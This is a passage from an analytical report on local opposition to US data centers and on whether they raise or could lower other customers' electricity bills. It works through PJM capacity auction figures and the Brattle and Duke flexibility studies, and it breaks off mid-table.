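Several of these towns, including Sunbury, Defiance and Conneaut, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Flexibility would not help a developer there. The 100-megawatt data center from the earlier examples could drop to 20 megawatts whenever the utility asked, but it would still exceed the limit the rest of the year. Residents who choose a limit on size are presumably worried about more than a few hours of peak demand.

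Google, one of the alliance's founders, proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, and on 16 June the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers. Superior can't block a project in another state, but the moratorium gives it time to set rules before it has to judge a similar one. Officials elsewhere have used such pauses to write rules on noise, water, electricity and the distance between data centers and homes.

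Officials in Independence County, Arkansas, went further on 10 August, enacting a moratorium that lasts through 2031, although no developer had proposed a specific project. They cited the limited local water supply. A data center that needed no grid upgrade would face the same objection unless it also used very little water.

In Michigan, residents of Ypsilanti Township have been fighting a data center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the state's Senate race, made one of his last campaign stops there and backed a local moratorium and federal regulation. Neither sponsor is a technology company, which suggests that distrust of those companies isn't the only reason people oppose data centers.

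Petitions are weaker evidence of what neighbors want. One against a proposed data center in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, over a third of all the signatures Data Center Watch counted in that period. Many signers probably live nowhere near the site, so the total reflects the campaign's reach more than local opinion.

### Which objections flexibility could answer

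If every data center cut its power use exactly when the grid needed it to, this would remove some of the costs that residents fear, mainly grid upgrades and the capacity that utilities buy to meet peak demand. It would not settle who pays the other costs. The flexible data center on a discounted rate, described earlier, still left its neighbors with costs to pay. Half the respondents in a Consumer Reports survey said that passing data center costs on to residents was unacceptable (Corbett, 2026, *New Consumer Reports Study Shows Americans Don't Want To Pay For Data*). Cutting power use at peak hours would not fully address their objection unless rates were addressed too.

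Perfect flexibility would help more with reliability. A data center that stays off the grid during a shortage can't deepen it, and one with batteries might even ease it. People who worry about blackouts on the hottest day of the year would have much less reason to worry about such a data center. The remaining risk is that many data centers suddenly disconnect at once, as happened in Northern Virginia in July.

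These two concerns make up a large part of the backlash. In February, Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, asked people what concerned them most about AI data centers near homes. Higher utility costs came first at 64%, followed by the fear that technology companies would press local governments to give up public land or farmland (60%) and by outages (59%). The question used rather loaded descriptions and let people choose more than one, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. It suggests that the alliance is addressing real concerns, but also that a data center could satisfy the grid operator and still face local opposition.

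Of the local harms, water use has the clearest numbers. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, described data centers' water use to Ramakrishnan and Sanders as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A single large campus can strain a small town's supply. Such strain may become more common, because 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but developers plan to build most new ones in rural areas. Operators promote closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, but critics reply that even efficient systems can strain local supplies if the campus is large enough.

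Communities also object to tax breaks for data centers. In March, Climate Power (2026) found that 49% of people thought data centers often get large tax breaks without giving the community enough relief in return, while 16% thought that their tax revenue lowers residents' bills and 35% weren't sure. In Texas, the campaign group Good Jobs First puts the projected cost of the state's sales tax exemption at nearly $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end the exemption. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters linked the tax breaks to their schools closing.

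Residents also object to how officials make decisions about data centers. Some developers have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, and several states have considered or adopted restrictions on these agreements. Nancy Antunes, a retired woman in Massachusetts, told the Associated Press that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community". Her complaint would apply equally to a data center with a good record of cutting its power use.

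Pollution is an older objection. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November results to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years and to anger over utility costs. Flexibility could reduce pollution if a data center pauses its computing, or increase it if the data center runs generators.

| Local objection | What perfectly flexible power use would change |
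|---|---|
| Water | A little less cooling on hot afternoons if computing pauses, and almost nothing if batteries keep the computers running |
| Noise | Quieter for a few hours if computing pauses, but louder if generators start |
| Air pollution | Less from power plants that run at the peak, but more near the site if it uses generators |
| Land | Possibly fewer new power lines, with the same buildings and perhaps some extra space for batteries |
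| Tax breaks | Nothing |
| Secrecy | Nothing, and a confidential flexibility contract would add to it |

### Selling flexibility to the neighbors

Sivaram told Harder that the alliance wants communities to see data centers as assets rather than burdens. Harder called convincing them "a tall order". Her article on the launch quotes no resident or local official, so it is better evidence of the alliance's hopes than of public opinion.

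Before the alliance existed, Citizens Action Coalition planned to intervene over Google's contract for a flexible data center in Indiana. Google and the utility could meet the group's demand for transparency without changing how the data center runs.

AEMA plans to make its case to federal and state regulators, regional grid operators and utilities, according to Harder. They are the right bodies to change the rules on grid connections, but they don't control local zoning. A data center could qualify for the faster connection AEMA proposes even in an Ohio town whose voters have just banned it.

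## Have data centers raised other customers' bills?

In PJM's territory, there is strong evidence that data centers have raised one part of other customers' bills, the cost of capacity. The evidence is much weaker for energy, transmission lines and the local grid. Nationally, however, growing demand tended to go with lower electricity prices up to 2024.

Data centers raise bills if other customers pay more than they would have paid without them. Rising bills in a year of heavy construction don't prove this, because fuel prices, storms and old equipment push bills up too. Estimating what customers would otherwise have paid is fairly easy for capacity in PJM, where one auction sets the price and the market monitor can rerun it with different assumptions. The same estimate is very hard to make for a transmission line that serves a data center, a steel mill and 50,000 homes.

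The monitor's accounts show which wholesale costs have grown. According to the August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), supplying a megawatt-hour in PJM cost 46.5% more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier:

| Cost per megawatt-hour | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | $23.96 |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | $11.23 |
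| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | $1.14 |
| Other services and administration | $1.71 | $2.34 | $0.63 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | $36.96 |

Energy accounts for about two thirds of the increase and capacity for most of the rest. These are wholesale costs, so they don't include the cost of the local grid of poles, wires and small transformers.

### Five capacity auctions

Each auction covers a year of supply that begins in June. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices for most of its territory, along with estimates of what they would have been without a price cap:

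| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No cap |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | No cap |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $554.72 |

Capacity prices rose ninefold in the 2025/26 auction, when PJM had little spare capacity. It turned away only about 1,000 megawatts of offered capacity, down from about 8,500 the year before. The price rise somewhat overstates the change, because PJM had begun rating power plants more strictly, so most counted for fewer megawatts than before. Total charges also grew because the auction now included Dominion's territory in Virginia, which had previously arranged its own capacity.

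After that result, PJM agreed with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, to cap the price at roughly $325 and set a floor of roughly $175. The limits first covered two auctions but now apply to supply years through 2029/30, according to Power Magazine. All three auctions since then have cleared at the cap. The exact cap varies slightly each year because of a technical conversion, so the drop from $333.44 to $325 reflects a lower cap rather than more plentiful power.

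The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. PJM simulated the 2028/29 auction without the cap, and charges came out $13.3 billion higher, with the price around Chicago reaching $776.69. PJM cautions that plant owners might have made different offers if there had been no cap.

PJM warns that a price cap can reduce investment in new supply. But even $325, more than eleven times the 2024/25 price, has attracted very little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied 525 megawatts in the latest auction, down from 774 in the one before.

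At the state legislature's request, New Jersey's utility board investigated why high capacity prices haven't led to many new power plants. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, found that permitting, siting and equipment shortages prevent developers from responding quickly to high prices. Developers also hesitate because an auction guarantees a price for only one year, while the market's rules and the data center forecasts keep changing. This weakens the usual defense of high capacity prices, because customers are paying more for scarce supply without getting many new plants in return.

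### The auctions without data centers

The monitor estimates data centers' effect by rerunning each auction. It removes their demand from PJM's forecast, finds the price at which the remaining demand would have met the supply offered, and recalculates total charges. It attributes the difference between the actual and recalculated totals to data centers.

The July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts that gap at $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction. Over four auctions it comes to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total. The trade publication RTO Insider reports that the monitor's estimate for the 2025/26 auction was $9.3 billion, the largest of the four.

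| Year of supply | Data center demand in the forecast | Charges due to data centers | Charges without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 megawatts | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 megawatts | $7.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 megawatts | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 megawatts | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

The price cap explains much of why the charges due to data centers fell even as their demand nearly tripled. It holds down the actual total but has little effect on the rerun, where the price is already lower. If the latest auction had reached the $29.7 billion in PJM's uncapped simulation, the difference between the actual total and the rerun would have been almost $20 billion.

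The monitor's reruns, in the last column, imply that charges for 2028/29 would be $10.1 billion even without any data centers, more than four times the actual total for 2024/25. Some of that comes from Dominion's return and the new plant ratings, and some from a shortage of supply. The monitor itself says that data centers did not cause the whole increase in capacity costs.

Data centers pay capacity charges too, so other customers don't bear the full $29.4 billion. For 2028/29, charging data centers for 21,470 megawatts at $325 per megawatt-day for 365 days would raise roughly $2.5 billion. If every data center in the forecast opens and pays its share, other customers pay about $3.8 billion of that year's $6.3 billion. If the only data centers paying are those already reflected in PJM's underlying demand data, about 5,000 megawatts, they contribute about $0.6 billion and other customers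 pay $5.7 billion. The real burden on other customers is lower in either case, since some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect their customers from the auction price.

Customers have not yet been billed for much of the monitor's total. The charges for 2027/28 and 2028/29, which include $12.8 billion of it, start in June 2027 and June 2028.

These estimates measure the effect of forecast demand from data centers as well as actual demand. PJM later lowered its summer forecast for 2027/28 by 4,400 megawatts, according to R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, but it had already run the auction for that year. Howland (2026) then reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers so much that an extra purchase of capacity might shrink from 6,800 megawatts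 to 630. Two weeks later, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that ratepayer advocates and the monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast.

### From the auction to a monthly bill

Take a household that draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 megawatts, when the system is at its peak. If its supplier passes on the auction price directly, its capacity cost is:

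monthly cost = 0.003 × price per megawatt-day × 365 ÷ 12

At $28.92, this comes to $2.64 a month. At $269.92, it comes to $24.63, about $22 more. At each of the three capped prices, it comes to roughly $30.

Only part of this is due to data centers. In 2025/26, they would have paid about $0.8 billion of the $14.7 billion, leaving $13.9 billion for everyone else, compared with $5.4 billion in the monitor's rerun. Data centers therefore account for about 60% of what other customers paid for capacity, or $15 of this household's $24.63. The same calculation for 2028/29 gives about $8 of $29.66, though the $8 would have been far higher without the cap.

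If the household's whole bill was $150 a month before the jump, an extra $22 raises it by about 15%. Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025 and blame capacity prices for part of the increase. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put the rise across PJM's territory at about 20%. Capacity prices could plausibly explain most of an increase that size, and data centers could account for about ten percentage points of it.

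In the next auction, the price rose from $269.92 to $329.17, which adds $5.41 a month, or about 3%, to the bill in the example. PJM expected that auction to raise bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to American Experiment's *PJM electricity prices hit record due to AI*, so the example seems about right.

Actual bills vary widely around that figure. A home with electric heating or heavy air conditioning may draw much more than 3 kilowatts at the peak. Many suppliers buy power under multi-year contracts, which delay and smooth the increase. New Jersey's customers are unusually exposed to the auction price because the state relies on PJM's markets for its power, while a customer in West Virginia, whose utility owns power plants, may be affected very little.

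PJM's capacity prices have barely changed since the 2026/27 auction, so another sharp rise in bills in its territory in the summer of 2027 would have to have some other cause.

### Energy, transmission and the local grid

Joseph Bowring, the head of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have also raised other customers' energy and transmission costs. He is probably right, but the firm's headline estimates don't include these costs. It calculates that data centers added $10.48 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total. Utility Dive noted that this figure covers only the data centers' effect through the capacity market.

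Weather and PJM's own practices seem to explain much of the increase in energy prices. The average real-time price rose by $20.79 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Monitoring Analytics attributes $7.26 of that increase to fuel and similar costs, and $9.43 to penalty prices that apply when the power flowing over a line exceeds the line's limit and no power plant can relieve the overload. These penalties usually start at $2,000 per megawatt-hour, so a few hours of them can noticeably raise the average for half a year.

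Most of the overloads on the large 500-kilovolt lines occurred around Winter Storm Fern in late January. Monitoring Analytics also found that PJM often triggers the penalties itself by lowering a line's limit, typically by 5%, and considers about 94% of those cases incorrect. These mistakes would be expensive even without data centers, though data centers may have added to the costs by loading the lines more heavily. On 26 May, lines in Northern Virginia's Data Center Alley exceeded their limits for several hours.

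There are other signs that data centers affect energy prices. PJM's average demand grew by 2.2% in the first seven months of 2026, with faster growth in off-peak hours (2.6%) than in peak hours (1.7%). Customers that run day and night, as data centers do, would produce that pattern. But estimating the effect on prices in dollars would require simulating the energy market hour by hour without data centers, while accounting for overloaded lines. That is a much bigger job than rerunning one auction a year.

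Transmission costs have risen only slightly in recent months. Customers in PJM paid $9.4 billion for transmission in the first seven months of 2026, up from $8.7 billion, and the cost per megawatt-hour rose by 6.3%. The part of that cost that covers upgrades planned across the region fell by 5.7% per megawatt-hour. These figures are only mildly reassuring because utilities usually don't charge for a line until it enters service, so customers may not yet be paying for many of the lines that utilities are planning for data centers.

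Splitting the cost of those lines will be harder than splitting capacity charges. A utility might need a new line because of a data center, but build it larger to replace an old one and serve a growing suburb. The data center's fair share would then depend on an estimate of what the utility would have built without it.

The charge for the local grid is the part of the bill least likely to reflect data centers. Large data centers usually connect to high-voltage lines and make little use of the poles and neighborhood transformers that serve homes. Much of that equipment is old, and utilities would have to replace it even without data centers. If a household's distribution and capacity charges rise in the same year, the household sees only one increase and may blame data centers for all of it.

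### Growing demand and falling prices

The best-known evidence on the other side is an October 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, the consultancy whose estimate Sivaram cites. It found that growth in US electricity demand from 2019 to 2024 was associated with falling inflation-adjusted prices. This fits the alliance's argument that new customers help pay for existing lines and plants.

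The study's period ended five months before the $269.92 capacity price took effect in June 2025. PJM had plenty of spare capacity until then. In its auctions for the supply years from 2019/20 to 2024/25, it bought enough to leave total reserves of about 20% to 23% above peak demand, compared with 14.7% in the latest auction. A new data center can lower rates when the system has spare capacity but raise them once that capacity is gone, so the study and the monitor's reruns may both be right.

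Growth may reduce prices, but the two could also be associated because data centers and factories look for places where power is cheap and utilities can expand easily. Anyone using the result to predict the effect of future data centers would need to separate these explanations.

Another difficulty is that a data center in Virginia can raise capacity prices for a household in New Jersey, because in recent auctions nearly everyone in PJM's territory has faced the same price. Comparing states with fast and slow growth would therefore miss much of the effect, since prices rise in both. This wouldn't have mattered much when capacity cost $28.92, but it matters now that the price is much higher.

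Real electricity prices can also fall while household bills rise. If prices in general rise by 20% and electricity rises by 15%, electricity has become cheaper in real terms, but a household's bill for the same usage is still 15% higher. And if a utility signs up a huge customer at a low rate, its average price across all customers falls even if household rates don't. Residents worried about their own bills need to know what happened to household rates.

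### Is PJM to blame?

Boswall and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, place most of the blame on PJM. They spent six months reconstructing PJM's model for deciding how much capacity it needs, and concluded that the model undercounts existing power plants by about 4 gigawatts. They argue that it gives gas plants too little credit for running more efficiently in cold air, and that it overstates the risk of winter breakdowns because owners have protected their plants better since Winter Storm Elliott.

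They estimate that these errors cost customers about $12 billion over two supply years. For 2025/26, they calculate that better modeling would have saved $6.7 billion, even though PJM would have bought only 14 megawatts less capacity. The saving is so large because a higher price for the last plant PJM selects raises the payment to every plant.

They also criticize the market's design. PJM pays existing plants the same high price it offers to attract new ones, which they say no other capacity market does. It offers one-year contracts that start too soon for a developer to build a plant in time, and it has been slow to connect new plants. New Jersey's investigators, who had no obvious reason to favor data centers, reached much the same conclusion about the short contracts.

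The $12 billion figure is less certain than the criticism of the design. SemiAnalysis sells access to its energy model and reconstructed PJM's calculations from outside. PJM also has reason to be cautious about winter, because underrating a plant costs money but overrating it could contribute to a blackout. Still, PJM has since moved in the direction the critics wanted. Capacity sold in its latest auction rose by about 3,700 megawatts, which PJM attributes mainly to higher plant ratings and fewer plants staying out of the auction.

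That change did not bring the price below the cap, and SemiAnalysis's proposed further correction probably wouldn't have either, because it would add 3.8 gigawatts and the auction fell 6.8 gigawatts short of PJM's target. The modeling argument is therefore much stronger for 2025/26 and 2026/27 than for the latest auction.

It is misleading to look for a single cause of the 2025/26 charges, because the estimates for different causes overlap. The monitor attributes $9.3 billion of that year's charges to data centers, and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to bad modeling. These add up to $16 billion, which is more than the $14.7 billion customers were charged in total.

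Both can still be right. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts of capacity and has 105, and the price is $50. Data centers then add 4 megawatts of demand, and stricter ratings remove 4 megawatts of supply. The region is now 3 megawatts short, and the price jumps to $300. With only one of these changes, it would have had 1 megawatt to spare and a price of perhaps $60. Removing either one therefore lowers the price by $240, although the two together raised it by only $250.

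The same applies to slow permits, retired plants and turbine shortages. PJM blames its latest shortages on a surge in data center demand and global supply chain problems. The New Jersey investigators call data centers the primary driver of the current risk to supply, but they also blame a market design that doesn't get new plants built. Adding up dollars can't settle which cause is the "real" one, so it is more useful to ask which cause somebody can change, and how quickly.

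Newer research has not settled how much data centers affect bills. In September 2026, consultants for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission compared possible futures for PJM with and without new data centers. That is the right kind of comparison, but their key findings are about reliability in the coming years. A causal study of recent bills would have to compare PJM's customers with similar customers in other regions before and after June 2025, and separate the effect of data centers from the effects of everything else that changed that year, including how PJM rated its power plants.

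## Would flexible data centers lower other customers' bills?

Flexible data centers can lower other customers' bills, but the saving is likely to be small and depends heavily on what the data centers pay. The alliance's main evidence is the Brattle Group's estimate that each 10% gain in system utilization lowers rates by about 3.4%. The estimate comes from a model of one hypothetical utility, in which data centers supply less than half of the flexibility.

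Sivaram repeated the estimate much as The Brattle Group had publicized it. Brattle's press release, *New Brattle Report Finds Better Utilization of Existing Power Grid Could Save*, gives it in one sentence, with the condition "all else equal". Brattle was more careful in the report itself, published in March 2026.

### The imaginary utility

*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026) starts with a mid-sized utility whose customers draw 3,000 megawatts at the peak and 1,500 on average. It has about 3,500 megawatts of generating capacity, slightly more than it needs to meet the peak with a 15% reserve, so its utilization is 43%. The average rate across all its customers is 14.0 cents per kilowatt-hour.

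They then add 1,000 megawatts of new demand. Half of it comes from customers such as data centers, which connect to high-voltage lines and on average use 70% of their maximum. The other half comes from electric cars, heat pumps and similar equipment on the local grid, which average 40% of theirs.

If the utility meets all of this demand by building plants and lines, everyone's rates rise by 1.4%. New capacity costs 30% more per megawatt than the capacity already in the utility's rates, but the new customers pay rates based on the old average cost, so their payments don't cover the added expense. This part of the model is fairly uncontroversial. Evolved Energy Research, which models power systems, also expects costs to rise when utilities serve "firm" data centers, which never cut their power use.

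In the better case, the utility builds much less. Half of the new high-voltage demand, 250 megawatts, requires no new plants or lines because the customers responsible for it cut their use at the peak or generate their own power. The utility also spends $25 million a year on 500 megawatts of batteries, efficiency measures, controlled car charging and other flexible equipment, mostly in other customers' homes and businesses. It sells almost the same amount of electricity as before, and the average rate falls to 13.5 cents.

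| | No growth | Growth with ordinary building | Growth with better utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate per kilowatt-hour | 14.0 cents | 14.2 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Change from no growth | | +1.4% | −3.4% |
| Utilization | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Generating capacity this implies | 3,500 megawatts | about 4,700 megawatts | about 3,900 megawatts |

The better case saves 3.4% compared with no growth at all and 4.8% compared with ordinary building, which is an easier test.

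### What the short version leaves out

The "10%" is ten percentage points, from 43% to 53%, a relative increase of 23%. Someone who read it as a relative increase of 10% would expect a 3.4% saving when utilization rose from 43% to about 47%. Interpolating between the two growth cases gives a saving of only about half a percent at 47%, because the first few points of improvement just cancel the increase that ordinary building would have caused.

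"Each" is also misleading, because Hledik and colleagues model only one such gain. In their most extreme scenario, the utility serves all 1,000 megawatts without new infrastructure costs, and rates fall by 11%. Even then, utilization would reach only about 59%, so a second ten-point gain would require more new customers. They also warn of diminishing returns. Local equipment needs hours of light use to cool down, and utilities need spare capacity for maintenance and extreme weather. Ryan Hledik, the lead author, told Utility Dive that spare capacity is harder to find than it was two years ago, because data centers have been connecting in the places that had it.

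The most important omission is the portfolio. In the model, it replaces 450 megawatts of generating capacity, 125 megawatts of transmission and 200 megawatts of the local grid, after a discount for when its equipment would be unavailable or in the wrong place. The flexible data centers replace 250 megawatts of generation and 250 megawatts of transmission, but none of the local grid, which accounts for 40% of the utility's costs.

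Hledik and colleagues tested seven alternative scenarios, but none has flexible data centers without the portfolio, the case most relevant to AEMA's argument. Their cost assumptions allow a rough estimate of that case. Generation and transmission capacity each make up 15% of the utility's costs, or about $92,000 a year per megawatt of peak demand. New capacity costs 30% more, so avoiding 250 megawatts of each would save about $60 million a year, or a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That would lower the rate from 14.2 cents to just under 13.9, about 1% below the rate with no growth.

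This is a little unfair to data centers, because the cars and heat pumps in the model need expensive local equipment, which pushes rates up. If data centers were the only new customers, rates would fall by around 2% by the same arithmetic. Either reduction would be welcome, but both are smaller than 3.4%.

The portfolio may also cost more than $50 per kilowatt a year. Hledik and colleagues assumed that data center companies or the participating customers would pay for much of the equipment when they chose that price. One of their scenarios doubles it to $100, which adds $25 million a year and would reduce the saving by about one percentage point. The saving would disappear only if the price exceeded $200. If data centers paid for the whole portfolio, everyone else's saving would increase by about one percentage point.

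GridLab, a non-profit that advises on grid policy, and the Utilize Coalition commissioned the study. The coalition's members included Google, Tesla, Carrier, Renew Home, SPAN, Sparkfund and Verrus. Google and Verrus were later among AEMA's founders and launch partners. Several of the others sell the kind of equipment in the portfolio, and coalition members reviewed a draft of the study. According to Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion*, the coalition had launched the week before to promote state bills on grid utilization and had supported one in Virginia.

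The sponsorship is a reason to check the assumptions, which Hledik and colleagues publish in an appendix. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept and ask regulators to study their own utilities before acting on it. They also leave out other causes of rising rates, such as fuel prices and the replacement of old lines. US rates rose an average of 5.6% a year over the last five years they cover, so a one-time 3.4% fall would offset about seven months of increases.

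Hledik and colleagues estimate national savings of $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years, or roughly $3 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. This figure, the report's largest, needs similar caution because it is extrapolated from one utility to the whole country, including regions where utilities don't own power plants and the model fits less well.

### How a discount can erase the saving

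*The Untapped Grid* also contains a simpler example, which makes it easier to see what the saving depends on. The numbers are hypothetical. The change in everyone's rate is:

rate change = (cost of serving new customers + cost of flexibility − revenue from new customers) ÷ total sales

Existing customers buy 13 million megawatt-hours a year, and new customers buy another 5 million. The plants, lines and energy for the new customers cost $350 million a year, and the utility spends $30 million on flexibility. The new customers pay $450 million. The remaining $70 million, spread over all 18 million megawatt-hours, lowers rates by $3.89 per megawatt-hour, or about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is about 3% of the starting rate of 14 cents.

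Without flexibility, serving the new customers costs $500 million. They still pay $450 million, so the utility is $50 million short and raises rates by about 0.3 cents. The example therefore assumes that spending $30 million on flexibility avoids $150 million in other costs. A utility with few cheap ways to cut its peak would save less for each dollar it spent.

Now keep the flexibility exactly as it is, and suppose the state offers the new customers a discount:

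| Revenue from new customers | Discount | Change in everyone's rate | Monthly bill for 900 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | none | −0.39 cents | $3.50 lower |
| $415 million | 8% | −0.19 cents | $1.75 lower |
| $380 million | 16% | none | no change |
| $340 million | 24% | +0.22 cents | $2.00 higher |

A discount of about 16% eliminates the saving, and a larger one makes other customers worse off than if the new customers had never come. A 20% overrun in construction costs, from $350 million to $420 million, would also eliminate the saving.

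Regulators do face pressure to offer low rates. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings about data centers' rates. It found that large technology companies had repeatedly told regulators that unfavorable rates could lead them to invest elsewhere, and it questioned utilities' claims that other customers were insulated from data centers' costs. According to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), however, some analyses found that data centers pay more than it costs to serve them, which could lower other customers' rates. Both findings can be true, since one utility can charge data centers enough to cover their costs while another gives them a discount.

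A flexible data center may automatically get a kind of discount, because it can avoid much of its share of costs by staying off the grid at the peak, as in the earlier table of transmission payments. Hledik and colleagues charge for capacity according to peak demand, but they list no reduction for the 250 megawatts that need no new capacity.

Data centers would owe $46 million a year for those 250 megawatts, at $92,000 per megawatt for generation and the same for transmission. If they didn't pay it, the 3.4% saving would shrink to about 1.6%, and the 2% saving in the version where data centers are the only new customers would disappear. This is probably the most serious weakness in using the Brattle study to support AEMA's case, because the alliance wants flexible data centers to get credit for the costs they avoid.

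### Does the result apply to PJM?

The model works best for a utility that owns its power plants, because each new customer helps pay the plants' fixed costs.

In most of PJM's territory, where the auction sets the price of capacity, a new customer can raise that price for everyone instead. If PJM can rely on a data center to be off the grid when demand peaks, the price need not rise, but the data center doesn't lower this part of other customers' bills either.

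Hledik and colleagues discuss these regions on a single page. They say that better utilization can directly lower distribution rates, which can make up a third or more of a household's bill. This is a good argument for home batteries and smart thermostats, but it hardly applies to large data centers, which in the model connect to high-voltage lines and pay nothing for distribution. They add that utilities pay for generation and transmission according to their share of peak demand, so reducing the peak can save money. They concede that capacity prices "may remain elevated" where demand grows much faster than supply, as in PJM.

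The price cap makes early savings even less likely. PJM's latest auction fell about 6,800 megawatts short of its target, and the forecast included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand. To close the gap, data center operators would have had to promise to cut nearly a third of that demand, and PJM would have had to trust them enough to lower its forecast.

Suppose instead that the data centers had promised to cut their demand by a tenth. PJM would still have been short of capacity, so it would have bought about the same amount at the same capped price, for the same total of $16.4 billion. But the data centers' share of peak demand would have been smaller, so at $325 per megawatt-day they would have paid about $255 million less, and other customers would have paid that much more.

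For that money, other customers would have received a lower risk of blackouts, because the shortage would be smaller. They would also start to save money if enough data centers became flexible that the price fell below the cap. Each $5 fall in the price is worth about $250 million a year across PJM's territory. In the short run, however, modest flexibility could shift costs onto households even if every data center kept its promise.

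The 2025 study *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* modeled the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the western grid, and also found that flexible data centers reduced the cost of running and expanding the power system in every scenario. But those savings can go to plant owners, data centers or households. E3 similarly says that in PJM, the effect on other customers will depend on how utilities divide costs and what regulators approve.

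The savings for a household are also small compared with the recent increases. A 3.4% saving on 900 kilowatt-hours a month at 14 cents each is about $4.30. In the earlier PJM example, data centers added about $15 a month to a household's capacity cost in 2025/26, and would add about $8 a month in 2028/29 under the cap.

### Duke's estimate

A month before Brattle's report came out, Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing at Duke University published a study of how data center flexibility could affect the power system over the next five to ten years. Duke's summary of the study, *Key Takeaways* (Nicholas Institute, 2026), says flexibility lowers retail electricity prices by roughly 0.5% to 2.8%, or about 60 cents to $3.50 on a $126 monthly bill.

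Ross and Ewing use a different method from Brattle's. They estimate which plants utilities would build and run under different amounts of data center growth and flexibility. Flexible data centers reduce demand in the most expensive hours, so utilities build fewer gas plants. In most scenarios, this saves $40 billion to $150 billion in construction, operating and fuel costs over the decade.

Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* describes three of the scenarios:

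| How flexible data centers are | Reduction in new gas plants |
|---|---|
| They disconnect completely in the costliest 1% or 2% of peak hours | Up to 15%, or roughly 12 gigawatts |
| They can move 20% of their demand to other hours of the year | Nearly 20% |
| They can move 50% of their demand to other hours of the year | Nearly half |

Other scenarios let companies move computing between regions. That could save more, but Ross told Latitude Media that it is harder to model because it depends on where companies can find sites, networks and workers.

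Construction Dive overstated the finding when it wrote that a 1% to 2% reduction in data centers' peak demand can lower rates by 0.5% to 2.8%. The 1% and 2% are the share of hours in which data centers leave the grid entirely. The price range also covers all the modeled scenarios, including those where data centers move far more of their computing. A small commitment would presumably lower rates by an amount near the lower end, though Duke's summary doesn't break the range down.

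These savings are relative to a future in which data centers do little to adjust their demand, so they are more comparable to Brattle's 4.8% than to its 3.4%. The Duke study doesn't show that households would pay less than they would without new data centers.

Data centers gain the most per unit of electricity. Their average price falls by $2.50 to $8 per megawatt-hour. Other customers save 0.5% to 2.8%, which is about $0.70 to $3.90 per megawatt-hour at a retail rate of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that has to buy batteries or delay profitable work needs some reward, so its larger gain isn't necessarily a bad deal, but it does give regulators room to ask data centers for more.

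The range also depends on data centers keeping their promises to disconnect. Latitude Media reports that the model doesn't account for the strict availability cloud customers expect, or for how utilities would enforce a commitment to disconnect. The study doesn't propose a particular tariff. The Nicholas Institute itself says readers should treat the findings as illustrations of broad trends.

### Who keeps the savings?

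Even when a data center brings in more money than it costs to serve, the surplus goes to the utility first and reaches households when the state commission changes rates. The Brattle model leaves out this delay by assuming that all the growth happens in the same year as the investment and that rates adjust immediately. It also assumes that shareholders keep only 10% of the net savings from the portfolio.

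In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill* (2026), an opinion article that Utility Dive published two months after AEMA's launch, Edward Burgess argues that some utilities are preventing the adjustment. He writes that rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs, but that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures and "lock in" higher rates. Burgess is a founding partner of the consultancy Current Energy Group, and in July he testified for advocacy groups before Louisiana's utility commission (*Direct Testimony of Edward Burgess*, 2026).

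Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, which exactly covers its costs of $1.4 billion. A data center then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours, and the utility's costs rise to $1.62 billion. For simplicity, every customer pays the same rate.

| What the commission does | Rate per kilowatt-hour | What the utility collects above its costs |
|---|---|---|
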